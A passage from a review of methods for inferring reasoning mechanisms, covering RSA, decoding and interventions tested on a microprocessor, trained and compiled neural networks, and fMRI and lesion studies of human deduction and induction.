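Difficulty is the hardest of these to separate from reasoning. Robinson and colleagues varied how many relations people had to combine at once, and as this number grew, accuracy during fMRI fell from 97 to 87 to 66 per cent. They used RSA to compare a matrix for relational complexity with a matrix for effort, built from people's errors and response times. The two matrices correlated at 0.81. Complexity matched the brain data better than effort did, but 367 of 376 regions matched the complexity matrix and 365 matched the effort matrix, so the maps alone don't distinguish them. The effort matrix may also have measured effort poorly, because people saw each puzzle for about five seconds before they could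 respond. The response times, which averaged between 0.74 and 0.93 seconds in the fMRI group, therefore leave out most of their thinking time.

A better design would include some puzzles that combine few relations but that people often get wrong, and some that combine many relations but that people usually get right. For a language model, the researcher would have to choose the puzzles again based on the model's own errors, which may fall on different puzzles than people's errors do.

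## Tests of these methods on systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows how the brain works out that Ann is taller than Cora, so researchers can't directly check whether an analysis of brain recordings has found the right mechanism. But they can run the same analysis on an artificial system that they already understand or can take apart, and compare the result with how that system actually works.

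### The microprocessor study

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, producing a wiring map from which the chip can be simulated running real software. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three behaviours of an animal.

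Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores on the chip). One-bit adders do the addition. Each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to a description like this one.

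They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The 186 are parts of simple components such as adders, and there is little reason to expect the same pattern with other games. But a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude from these results that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

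The recordings were misleading in a similar way. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, like neurons in visual areas, but the five they show have no direct role in setting it. Brightness and transistor activity probably both varied with the stage of the game. Activity averaged over parts of the chip also had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation.

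Other analyses were partly correct. Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal's future. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable results. Some of these patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Both are real variables in the chip, but identifying them does little to explain how it adds.

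Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because starting a game uses many operations at once. Experimenters can rarely isolate one operation in a brain, but doing so is easier in a language model, where two prompts can differ in a single respect.

One objection is that a microprocessor is a poor stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording accept that brains are analogue, noisy and far more parallel, and that they evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Brains also tolerate damage better than the chip, in which 44 per cent of the transistors were each indispensable to all three games. However, Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is deterministic, has one type of transistor and allows any experiment. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer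 the brain like a computer?* points to a deeper difference, which is that a chip has a hierarchy of modules but nobody knows whether a brain does. If a brain doesn't, a method's failure to find one in a chip matters less. The chip also never learned anything, and Jonas and Kording didn't test cross-validated decoding or RSA.

 The networks in the next experiments did learn, and the researchers tested them with the same methods that they use on brains.

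### Networks that compute two features equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value at a single position. The hard feature was whether the number of ones at four other positions was odd. The remaining 27 positions were noise. After training, the networks got both features right on new inputs.

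Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, used one feature at a time to predict the activation of every unit in the last layer before the outputs. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the total variance and the hard one only around 5 per cent, even though the two do the same job in that layer, since each only has to switch its own output on or off.

The network still relied on the weaker signal. By shifting the activations along the direction for the hard feature, the researchers could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than flipping the answers about the easy feature.

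Learning order explains part of the gap between easy and hard features. Networks learn the easy feature almost immediately, and when the researchers trained networks on the hard one first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, and each produces different patterns of activity. When the researchers kept the hard-first order and also counted every pattern related to the hard feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

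No simple correction will work, because the bias toward features that are easier to learn is sometimes reversed. In one experiment, ResNets, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, though colour was easier to learn. In transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, one layer mostly represented the nesting depth, and another mostly represented the type of the first bracket.

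The bias has a large effect on RSA. Suppose the easy feature explains 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature explains 5 per cent, along unrelated directions. The squared distances between inputs that differ in only the easy feature, only the hard feature, or both are then in the ratio 10:1:11. Across the four feature combinations, these distances correlate at 0.996 with those of a network that represents only the easy feature, and at −0.42 with those of a network that represents only the hard one. If both features explained the same amount of variance, both correlations would be 0.5.

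Lampinen and colleagues found the same distortion in trained networks. Two networks that computed only hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. This distortion is also a problem for noise ceilings that researchers estimate by comparing people with each other. If the two hard-feature networks were people, a model that computed only easy features might score above the ceiling without being able to solve the problems those people solve.

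An encoding model has the same bias, since the easy feature alone would predict ten times as much of the activity as the hard one. Decoding is less affected because a classifier can ignore large signals that don't help it. A probe can read both features from a network's noiseless activations, but the hard feature's weaker signal is more difficult to detect in noisy recordings. If measurement noise is the only obstacle and is equal in every unit, a decoder that reads the easy feature with 95 per cent accuracy would read the hard one with about 70 per cent.

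This bias matters for studies of reasoning because validity depends on how several parts of an argument combine, much as the hard feature depends on four inputs. A brain area could represent validity reliably and still seem to represent mainly topic or length. Nobody knows whether brains have this bias. Lampinen and colleagues note that brains probably learn by other rules and have to save energy, either of which could change the bias.

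In principle, a system's representations may reveal almost nothing about what it computes. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A linear decoder would recover nothing from such a system, even though every step of the calculation is correct. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which is some reason to expect brains and networks to use more readable formats.

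### High RSA scores between systems that use different information

RSA can also make systems look alike when they rely on entirely different information. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort small pictures into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They trained other networks on the same pictures with a single pixel added to each, whose position revealed the category. These networks learned to use only the pixel, sorting the pictures perfectly when it was there and performing close to chance when it was missing. The original network ignored the pixel.

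In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that categories the original network treated as similar had pixels close together. The RSA score between the original network and the pixel network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the researchers arranged the pixels differently. Similarly, a network that relied on a small patch in each picture matched recordings from an object-processing area in monkeys as well as a network that had learned to recognise the objects.

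The researchers had used the brain recordings to choose where to put the patches, so a real confound might seem unlikely to match brain data this well. In a further test they ignored the recordings and placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories. They put pixels for animate things near one another, for instance, and grouped the pixels for faces together within that area. The resulting network matched human brain data as well as one trained on ordinary pictures, while a network trained with randomly placed pixels matched less well. Many properties of ordinary pictures probably follow such a hierarchy. Dogs and cats, for example, resemble each other in colour and texture as well as in shape.

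These simulations don't show that a confound explains any particular published result. Dujmović and colleagues say they are not rejecting RSA itself, and they recommend using it to compare specific hypotheses. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) also calls for more studies that manipulate the images on theoretical grounds. Better statistics alone won't solve the problem. Schütt and colleagues report that conclusions from their RSA methods generalise correctly, but a misleading match will also generalise if every picture of the same type contains the confound.

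A low RSA score also doesn't show that two systems compute different things. In a network with only linear layers, one layer can stretch some activations and shrink others, and the next layer can undo the change. This alters the distances between activation patterns without altering the output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found that as such networks moved randomly between solutions, their RSA scores could fluctuate unpredictably even when the function was the same. RSA reflected function reliably only when extra constraints on the solution left just one possible similarity matrix.

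Encoding scores can miss real differences as well. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) simulated two brain regions and varied how similarly they responded to the properties of a stimulus. The encoding scores stayed flat throughout, as did several RSA scores. So even if a language model predicts two brain areas equally well, the areas may be responding to different properties of the text.

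### Information that a network does not use

A probe can succeed before a network has learned anything. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy, because the random weights preserved enough of the input. Trained networks can also contain information they don't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing.

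*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in vision transformers that count objects. These models divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens' activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little information about the count from them. These tokens may have carried intermediate results that later layers needed. Similarly, in the problem about heights, changing the token "Bea" could change the answer because it carries part of a premise, even though the token might not reveal who is tallest.

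A probe can also be accurate at so many layers that its accuracy doesn't show where a model uses the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) applied a probe to all 4,096 dimensions of each layer in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. The probe reached maximum accuracy at every layer, while interventions along one direction had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that direction was perfectly accurate at layer 5 but also informative across layers 0 to 15, so it narrowed the range of candidate layers without identifying a single one.

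To test more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher can remove that information and check whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), studies using this method found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is to the task. The removal has to be complete and selective. If a copy of the information remains, the model may behave as before, and if the researcher also removes something else, an unimportant variable may seem essential.

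### Transformers with a known algorithm

The most direct test uses a transformer whose algorithm a person wrote. RASP is a programming language for describing operations a transformer can perform, and a tool called Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) used Tracr to compile two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b", one directly and one in smaller steps. Their outputs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters made up of "a" and "b", so the two programs couldn't be distinguished by their outputs.

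The compiler records where it puts each intermediate result. For each of four such results, Lžičař disabled the two directions that carried it and measured how the output changed. Lžičař then tested which pairs of directions could reproduce this change if their strengths varied independently. On sequences held out from the fitting, the correct pair had an error of essentially zero, while pairs that corresponded to other named parts of the program had errors of at least 0.67. However, the best of 500 random pairs had an error of only 0.009 for one result and 0.058 for another, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in noisy recordings.

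Success also depended on where and how Lžičař intervened. At the programs' final outputs, every random pair did as well as the correct one. When the analysis allowed the two directions in a pair to mix, it could no longer identify the correct pair for three of the four intermediate results. Lžičař used the compiler's record to choose what to disable, so the test shows that a correct hypothesis can pass but leaves out the harder task of finding one.

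Compiled transformers are also unusual in that they often have more layers than they need and much longer vectors than ordinary transformers, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The paper describes a set of 86 programs with transformers that are supposed to be more realistic, because they are trained to respond to interventions as the original programs would. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead trains a compiled algorithm into an existing language model, so that researchers know part of the mechanism inside an otherwise ordinary model.

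In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough to perform the task. This often produced a simple, readable algorithm when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on. The method revealed far more than lesioning the microprocessor did, probably in part because each transformer had one narrow task and the researchers knew what form its algorithm might take.

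### Inferences that survive

Accurate decoding still shows that information is present, provided the researcher has ruled out simpler cues. An untrained copy of the model is a useful comparison, because if a probe does equally well on it, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of what the model learned. Failure to decode the same information from fMRI is much weaker evidence that it is absent, especially if the information depends on combining several premises.

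A high RSA score is evidence that two systems draw some of the same distinctions among the items tested. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the network with two tasks resembled the network with only the easy task because the two shared a computation. The resemblance doesn't show that they shared all their computations. Researchers can test items on which rival explanations disagree. They can also simulate data from each rival model and check whether their analysis identifies the one that produced the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) calls this the gold standard, but notes that most such tests of network models of the brain have used activations without noise.

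If an intervention changes the answer as predicted and leaves unrelated answers unchanged, it shows that the model can use the information, though there may be other mechanisms. Researchers usually choose what to change by decoding or a similar analysis, so they are likely to start with the strongest signals. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention can overwhelm other contributions. A theory can direct the search to weaker signals. For example, Jonas and Kording write that they could have looked for adders in the chip they studied if they had known it contained them.

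## Activation and lesion studies of human reasoning

The simplest imaging studies of reasoning compare the average signal in each brain area between two conditions and report where it is higher while people reason. An area with a higher signal may still be unnecessary for reasoning. Someone working out whether Ann is taller than Cora might silently repeat the names, which would activate the areas that produce inner speech even if the answer didn't depend on it. Repeating the experiment wouldn't solve this problem, because the inner speech would occur every time. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, and study people with brain damage instead. If people with damage to one area can no longer solve a type of problem, and people with equally large damage elsewhere can, then solving it normally depends on that area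 or on connections that pass through it.

### Functional localisers

Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, and in the frontal lobe they border areas that respond to almost any difficult task. If researchers average scans from many people at matching coordinates, they can measure a mixture of the two. A functional localiser avoids this. Each person does a short standard task with two conditions, and the researchers select the voxels that respond more to one condition than the other. They then measure how those voxels respond to reasoning problems.

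*Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual language localiser. People silently read 12-word sentences in one condition and lists of 12 pronounceable nonwords in the other, with each word or nonword shown for 0.45 seconds. Both conditions require people to recognise letters and sound them out, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The contrast between the conditions identifies much the same brain areas when people listen instead of reading, and does so in many languages.

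As with a decoder, researchers choose the voxels using one set of runs and measure how strongly those voxels respond to sentences using another. Some voxels will have passed the selection partly because of noise, so measuring the response in the same runs would exaggerate it.

### Four brain networks

*The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews the evidence on the network that this localiser finds, a set of strongly interconnected areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas respond to language whether people are reading, listening or speaking, and damage to them impairs language. They respond little to other demanding tasks, such as mental arithmetic.

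The multiple-demand network lies in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres. Its localiser uses a grid of 12 squares, some of which light up in turn, and compares trials in which people must remember eight locations with trials in which they must remember four. Many other pairs of hard and easy tasks pick out similar areas. *The interindividual variability of multimodal brain connectivity* uses a definition with 10 core regions and 17 surrounding ones in each hemisphere. Because the network responds to so many kinds of difficulty, a response to hard reasoning problems isn't by itself evidence of anything specific to reasoning.

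People also use separate networks to reason about minds and about physical objects. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what others believe or intend. In a task from *Shaping the physical world to our ends through the left PF technical-cognition area*, judging intentions activated the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides of the brain, and the tip of the right temporal lobe. The paper did not report activation in these areas for a version of the task that involved only physical events.

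Researchers locate the intuitive-physics network by showing people videos of unstable towers built from blue and yellow blocks. In one condition, people judge whether more blocks would fall on the red or the green half of the floor. In the other, they judge whether the tower has more blue or more yellow blocks. The videos are the same and the two judgements are equally hard, so neither the images nor the effort can explain a difference in brain activity between the conditions. In 40 people, Kean and colleagues found that the frontal and parietal areas identified this way overlapped with the multiple-demand network but not with the language network. Their fine-grained pattern of activity nevertheless differed from that of the multiple-demand network. The physics localiser controls for difficulty better than the language and multiple-demand localisers, whose conditions are not equally hard.

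### Pooled studies of deduction

In 2011 Prado and colleagues pooled 28 imaging studies of deduction, which until then had seemed to contradict one another. Oaksford (2015) summarises their analysis in *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*. Across all the studies, activity clustered mainly on the left, in several frontal areas, the posterior parietal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The areas also varied with the type of argument:

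- Relational arguments, such as the one about Ann, Bea and Cora, activated the posterior parietal cortex on both sides and the right middle frontal gyrus (a gyrus is a ridge of cortex).
- Categorical arguments, which use words like "all" and "some", activated the left inferior frontal gyrus and left basal ganglia.
- Propositional arguments, which use words like "if" and "or", activated the left posterior parietal cortex, the left precentral gyrus and the medial frontal gyrus.

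Prado and colleagues took these differences as evidence against any theory that all deduction works the same way, whether by applying formal rules to the premises or by imagining the situation and checking whether the conclusion holds in it. Only relational arguments activated the areas on both sides of the brain that spatial tasks usually activate, so people may compare heights by picturing them along a line but reason about "if" statements differently.

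This argument depends on knowing what each area does. Oaksford suspects that the shared left-sided areas mostly fill in missing information from general knowledge, as when someone hears that a neighbour has a dog and assumes that it barks. This inference isn't deductive, because learning that the dog is a toy would overturn it. Prado and colleagues had linked these areas to the idea that the left hemisphere interprets incoming information, and Oaksford points out that much of the evidence for that idea comes from people making this kind of inference when they look at pictures. He also notes that pooling studies keeps only what they have in common. If people reason about dogs with one set of areas and about money with another, both sets may be missing from the pooled result.

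In *Deductive-reasoning brain networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did a similar analysis of 702 coordinates from 69 contrasts in 38 articles. They treated each coordinate as the centre of a blurred ball, since a reported peak is only an estimate of where the activity was. They looked for places where balls from different experiments overlapped more than chance would predict. They found seven, all on the left side of the brain. Four were in the frontal lobe, and the others were in the parietal lobe, the insula (a fold of cortex hidden between the lobes) and the basal ganglia.

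This supports the 2011 result less than it seems to, because the two analyses share many experiments. Wang and colleagues added newer studies to those in earlier reviews. They write that they selected comparisons between reasoning and a baseline, but they probably pooled nearly every contrast in their table, since its 68 contrasts and 727 coordinates are close to the totals they report. The table includes 19 coordinates where activity was higher for probabilistic reasoning than for deduction. Another 43, more than from any other contrast, come from arguments about who did what to whom, which the original experiment included as a linguistic comparison for logic. These 43 coordinates may account for some of the apparent overlap between deduction and language.

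Even without such problems, a list of coordinates can't show whether deduction uses the language network, because the left inferior frontal gyrus contains adjacent language and multiple-demand areas, and the balls in the 2020 analysis were 10 mm wide at half their height. The choice of baseline task also affects the results. According to Wang and colleagues, this gyrus appears in the results when the baseline task requires only superficial processing of the sentences. Experiments that compare deduction with a memory task find no significant activity in language areas, even though the arguments are verbal.

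Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such evidence. *Conditional and syllogistic deductive tasks dissociate functionally during premise integration* (2010) reports activity in Broca's area, the part of the left inferior frontal gyrus best known for its role in language, when people combined the premises, and concludes that manipulating sentence structure is central to deduction. Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* by using magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in part of Broca's area. Fifteen people judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. Some pairs were about who did what to whom, such as "Y gave X to Z" and "X was given Z by Y". Others were about logic, such as one sentence stating that C is false if A or B is true and another stating that A and B are both false if C is true.

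After the pulses, people did significantly worse on the first kind of pair but not on the second. Pulses over a medial frontal area that earlier studies had linked to deduction had roughly the opposite effect, but the drop in logic performance was not significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this part of Broca's area matters for grammar than that the medial area matters for logic. Coetzee and colleagues also chose the number of participants to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a small contribution of Broca's area to deduction.

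### Reasoning without the language network

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) combined localisers with tests of brain-damaged patients. They scanned 29 adults, who all did the language and multiple-demand localisers, and at least 17 did each reasoning task.

In the induction task, people had to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. On each of eight problems, they typed the output for a new list and learned whether they were right. In the control task that followed, the experimenters showed them the rule and asked them to apply it to two more lists. Each person did both tasks for 40 rules, such as adding 2 to every number or removing repeats. Both tasks involve reading digits and producing a list, but only the first involves finding the rule. The first is presumably also harder, so comparing them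 doesn't fully separate induction from effort.

In the deduction task, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The easier arguments used modus ponens. For example, if a block is large, it isn't yellow; the block is large, so it isn't yellow. The harder ones used modus tollens. For example, if a block is large, it isn't yellow; the block is yellow, so it isn't large. Half of the arguments replaced the key words with nonwords such as "tep". People were slower and less accurate on modus tollens, though the two forms contain nearly the same words.

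In the matrix task, people saw four geometric patterns and chose the one that didn't belong. In the hard condition they had to discover a rule, while in the easy one they might see three identical shapes and a different one. Kean and colleagues view the hard condition as a mix of induction, to guess the rule, and deduction, to eliminate options.

The table shows the per cent signal change in the language network for each contrast, and whether the multiple-demand network responded. For comparison, reading sentences raised the language network's signal by 1.55 per cent more than reading nonwords did.

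| Contrast | People | Language network | Multiple-demand network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule minus applying it | 17 | +0.26 | Strong response |
| Modus tollens minus modus ponens | 23 | −0.04 | No significant response |
| Hard minus easy patterns | 17 | +0.15 | Strong response |

Only the first of the three effects in the language network was statistically significant. But the network's total response while people searched for a rule was about 0.4 per cent, lower than the 0.74 per cent for nonwords, so induction barely engaged it.

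The deduction result is harder to interpret because the language network responded strongly to both types of argument. Modus ponens alone raised its signal by 1.94 per cent above rest. Subtracting the response to easy arguments from the response to hard ones removes any process that both need equally, so the difference would also be zero if the language network did the same part of the inference in every argument. Kean and colleagues point out that ordinary sentences of similar length with no logic in them produced a comparable response. Reading is therefore enough to explain the activity, though this doesn't rule out a small contribution by the network to the inference.

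The multiple-demand network is known for responding to almost any kind of difficulty, so it is surprising that it didn't respond more to modus tollens. An earlier experiment by Coetzee and Monti had also separated areas sensitive to deduction from those sensitive to general difficulty. When Kean and colleagues searched the whole brain, they found several frontal and parietal areas that responded more to modus tollens and confirmed the effect in separate data.

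They also tested S.A. and G.S., two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both had extensive damage to left frontal and temporal language areas. S.A. was 45 when the damage occurred and 78 when tested, and G.S. was 48 when it occurred and 50 when tested. Both men scored at or near chance on several grammar tests. For example, they had trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin", where the meanings of the words alone don't indicate the answer.

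Their reasoning seemed unaffected. In a paper version of the induction task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 people of similar age without brain damage. On a standard matrix test with 30 problems, they solved 25 and 26, which is 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. People with milder aphasia would have been less informative, because they might have reasoned with what remained of the language network. The men's brains could have reorganised after injury and moved some functions elsewhere, but their grammar had not recovered.

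Two men are enough to show that an adult can do these tasks without normal grammar, but neither did the modus tollens task, because it is verbal. The evidence that deduction doesn't need language therefore comes from the matrix test. In the scanner, though, matrices engaged the multiple-demand network and modus tollens did not. Kean and colleagues call for nonverbal versions of purely deductive tasks. The results also come from adults who already know how to reason, so language might still help children learn to.

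### A network for abstract formal reasoning

In an earlier conference paper, *Deductive and Inductive Processing Dissociate in the Human Brain*, Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2024) scanned 16 people on the same induction and deduction tasks. They found 20 regions that responded more to modus tollens than to modus ponens. Only two of these regions, both in the left frontal lobe, showed no response at all to the grid-memory task. These two responded no more to the search for a rule than to modus ponens, and the researchers concluded that deduction and induction use different areas.

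A 2025 preprint from the same group, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a network of frontal areas separate from the language, multiple-demand, intuitive-physics and social-reasoning networks. But these areas respond robustly to induction, deduction, matrix problems, multiplication and division. This conflicts with the 2024 account if both studies identified the same areas, because those areas can't be both specific to deduction and generally involved in formal reasoning. If the areas are different, the brain may have more than one network specialized for reasoning.

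The 2025 account could explain why modus tollens engages areas that difficulty alone does not, since people have to treat "large" and "yellow" as if they were variables. Kean and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar explanation for why replacing the words with nonwords made no difference in the language network. Still, one laboratory produced all these results, using largely the same tasks. Other groups need to find the network using other deductive problems, and nobody knows yet whether damage to it impairs deduction.

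### Objections to separating language from reasoning

Some researchers think that language is part of how people think, and they cite several studies of aphasia in which people with worse language also did worse on nonverbal reasoning. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes aren't confined to single functional areas. Language areas lie next to areas with other functions, some of them concentrated in the same hemisphere, so a larger stroke is likely to damage both. Two abilities can therefore decline together even if neither depends on the other. A single patient who loses grammar but can still reason is harder to explain away, because no such patient should exist if reasoning required grammar.

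The reply would be stronger with scans showing that the patients who lost both abilities had damage in both networks. Kean's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a manuscript in preparation titled *Logic, Simple Arithmetic, and Language Co-Lateralize in the Human Brain*. If logic and language do tend to rely on the same hemisphere, that would help explain why left-sided strokes so often impair both.

A different objection comes from experiments on verbal interference. If people do worse on a nonverbal problem while repeating words aloud, they may have been using words to solve it. But doing almost anything else at the same time makes a hard problem harder. Kean and colleagues therefore want a comparison with an equally difficult nonverbal distraction, perhaps tapping a rhythm, and evidence that the verbal one interferes more. The nonverbal distraction should also interfere with some other task,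 because otherwise it may be too weak to matter. Many experiments don't meet these conditions. Repeating syllables also mostly occupies brain areas that control and perceive speech, while the theories at issue are about word meanings and grammar.

This reply weakens the existing evidence but does not show that inner speech plays no part in reasoning. Kean and colleagues accept that people may use the language network too briefly for fMRI to detect, though electrodes inside the skull could. They also accept that words, like digits and diagrams, help people by letting them store intermediate results outside the reasoning process. On their view, someone who mutters "so Bea is taller than Cora" is recording an inference made outside the language network.

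### Damage to the right frontal lobe

In the largest lesion study of reasoning so far, Mole and colleagues found that right-sided damage impaired reasoning more than left-sided damage. If the mainly left-sided areas in the pooled imaging studies were all necessary for reasoning, left-sided damage should have impaired it more. They tested 247 people with damage from a stroke or tumour on one side of the brain, though not everyone took every test. They compared the 102 people whose damage was mainly frontal to 74 with damage further back and 81 healthy people.

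The analogy test used sets of coloured numbers. People chose which of two sets followed the same abstract rule as an example set, such as having one item that differed from the rest. The deduction test had 24 relational problems. The premises settled the relation being asked about in 18 of them, as they do for Ann and Cora, and left it open in the other six. For example, if Chris gets better grades than both Helen and Dorothy, it doesn't follow that Helen gets better grades than Dorothy. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

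| Problems | Healthy | Left frontal damage | Right frontal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 79 | 73 | 63 |
| Deductions, relation settled | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| Deductions, relation left open | 76 | 66 | 48 |

The difference between left and right frontal damage was significant for analogies and deductions that left the relation open, but not for other deductions or the deduction test as a whole. Damage further back had little effect. Mole and colleagues suggest that both affected problem types require people to keep several new relations in mind at once, which earlier work had linked to the right frontal lobe.

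Strokes and tumours tend to damage the same neighbouring areas together, so an unimportant area can seem important because it lies next to an important one. Mole and colleagues used a statistical model that separates these patterns of damage from their effects on performance, and linked both tests and Raven's matrices, a well-known measure of fluid intelligence, to right frontal areas. In the same patients, naming words that begin with S and naming the ink colours of printed words both depended on left frontal areas, so the sample could reveal effects of damage on the left.

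The evidence is weaker for deduction than for analogy. Only 24 people with left and 31 with right frontal damage took the deduction test, and the left-right difference comes from only six questions. The correct answer was "no" for all six but "yes" for 12 of the other 18. A tendency to press "yes" would therefore lower scores mainly on those six, and the published percentages don't separate this from faulty reasoning.

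Earlier lesion studies were much smaller, and their findings differed. *Cortical bases of elementary deductive reasoning* (2009) found impairments after left and medial frontal damage but not after right frontal damage, though the right-sided group had only eight people and every problem had a definite answer. In 2007, Goel and colleagues had reported that left frontal damage impaired reasoning on problems with a definite answer, while right frontal damage impaired it on problems without one. But their study had only nine patients per side, most with penetrating head injuries, which often cause wider damage that scans miss.

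### Why the two kinds of evidence point to different sides

The findings disagree partly because the problems differed. Mole and colleagues used only relational deductions, the one type for which Prado and colleagues had found right frontal activity. Most of the left-sided activity came from arguments with "all", "if" and similar words. Prado and colleagues explained the right-sided activity by suggesting that people arrange the items along an imagined line. If so, right-sided damage should be most harmful when the premises fix a single order. But in the lesion study, the effect of right-sided damage differed clearly from that of left-sided damage only when the premises did not fix a single order.

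Lesion and imaging studies also measure different things. A lesion study measures performance on the whole task, including understanding the instructions, holding the premises in mind and checking the answer. An imaging contrast between hard and easy arguments subtracts the activity that the two have in common. If the right frontal lobe checks every answer in the same way, it could be essential to the task and still not show up in the contrast. Conversely, a left-sided area might respond to the wording of every argument even though people can do the task without it.

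The selection of patients could also hide left-sided effects. The left frontal group in Mole and colleagues' study did about as well as the others on tests of naming and grammar, so it probably included few people with severe aphasia. If the areas for deduction are close to the language areas, as the two left frontal regions from 2024 may be, people with damage there would often have had language problems too severe for a verbal test. The left-sided results on the word and colour tasks show that the sample covered some of the left frontal lobe, but it may not have covered those regions well.

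The conflict largely disappears for matrix problems. The multiple-demand network is on both sides of the brain, so activity on the left doesn't imply that people need the left side. S.A. and G.S. had lost much of their left frontal and temporal language areas and still scored far above average, which fits the finding that matrix performance depends mainly on the right frontal lobe. There is no comparable evidence for modus tollens, because the 2025 lesion study didn't include it and the two men couldn't take the verbal test.

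## Decoding and pattern-similarity studies of human reasoning

Lesion studies can show that people need the right frontal lobe for some kinds of reasoning, but they don't show what information it holds or in what format. Suppose an area becomes active while someone works out that Ann is taller than Cora from the premises that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cora. Its activity might reflect the order of the three people, the number of premises to combine, or only the effort of combining them. Decoding and representational similarity analysis (RSA) can distinguish these possibilities if the experiment varies them separately. Few experiments do, and most use tasks much simpler than a full deduction, such as remembering a rule for a few seconds.

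### The number of relations in a problem

Robinson and colleagues gave people puzzles in which a four-by-four grid contains some shapes and a question mark. Each of four shapes can appear only once in every row and column, and people have to work out which one belongs at the question mark. The easiest puzzles require looking along only one row or column, others require combining one row with one column, and the hardest require combining several rows and columns. The researchers designed every puzzle to take a single step so that the hardest ones wouldn't also require people to remember more intermediate answers.

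The complexity matrix predicts that puzzles at the same level will produce similar activity, and that activity will differ most between the easiest and hardest puzzles. Brain activity matched this prediction most strongly in frontal and parietal areas. In the EEG data, the match first became significant 2.5 seconds after the puzzle appeared and peaked at 4.1 seconds. People recognise shapes much sooner, so the timing fits a slower process such as combining relations.

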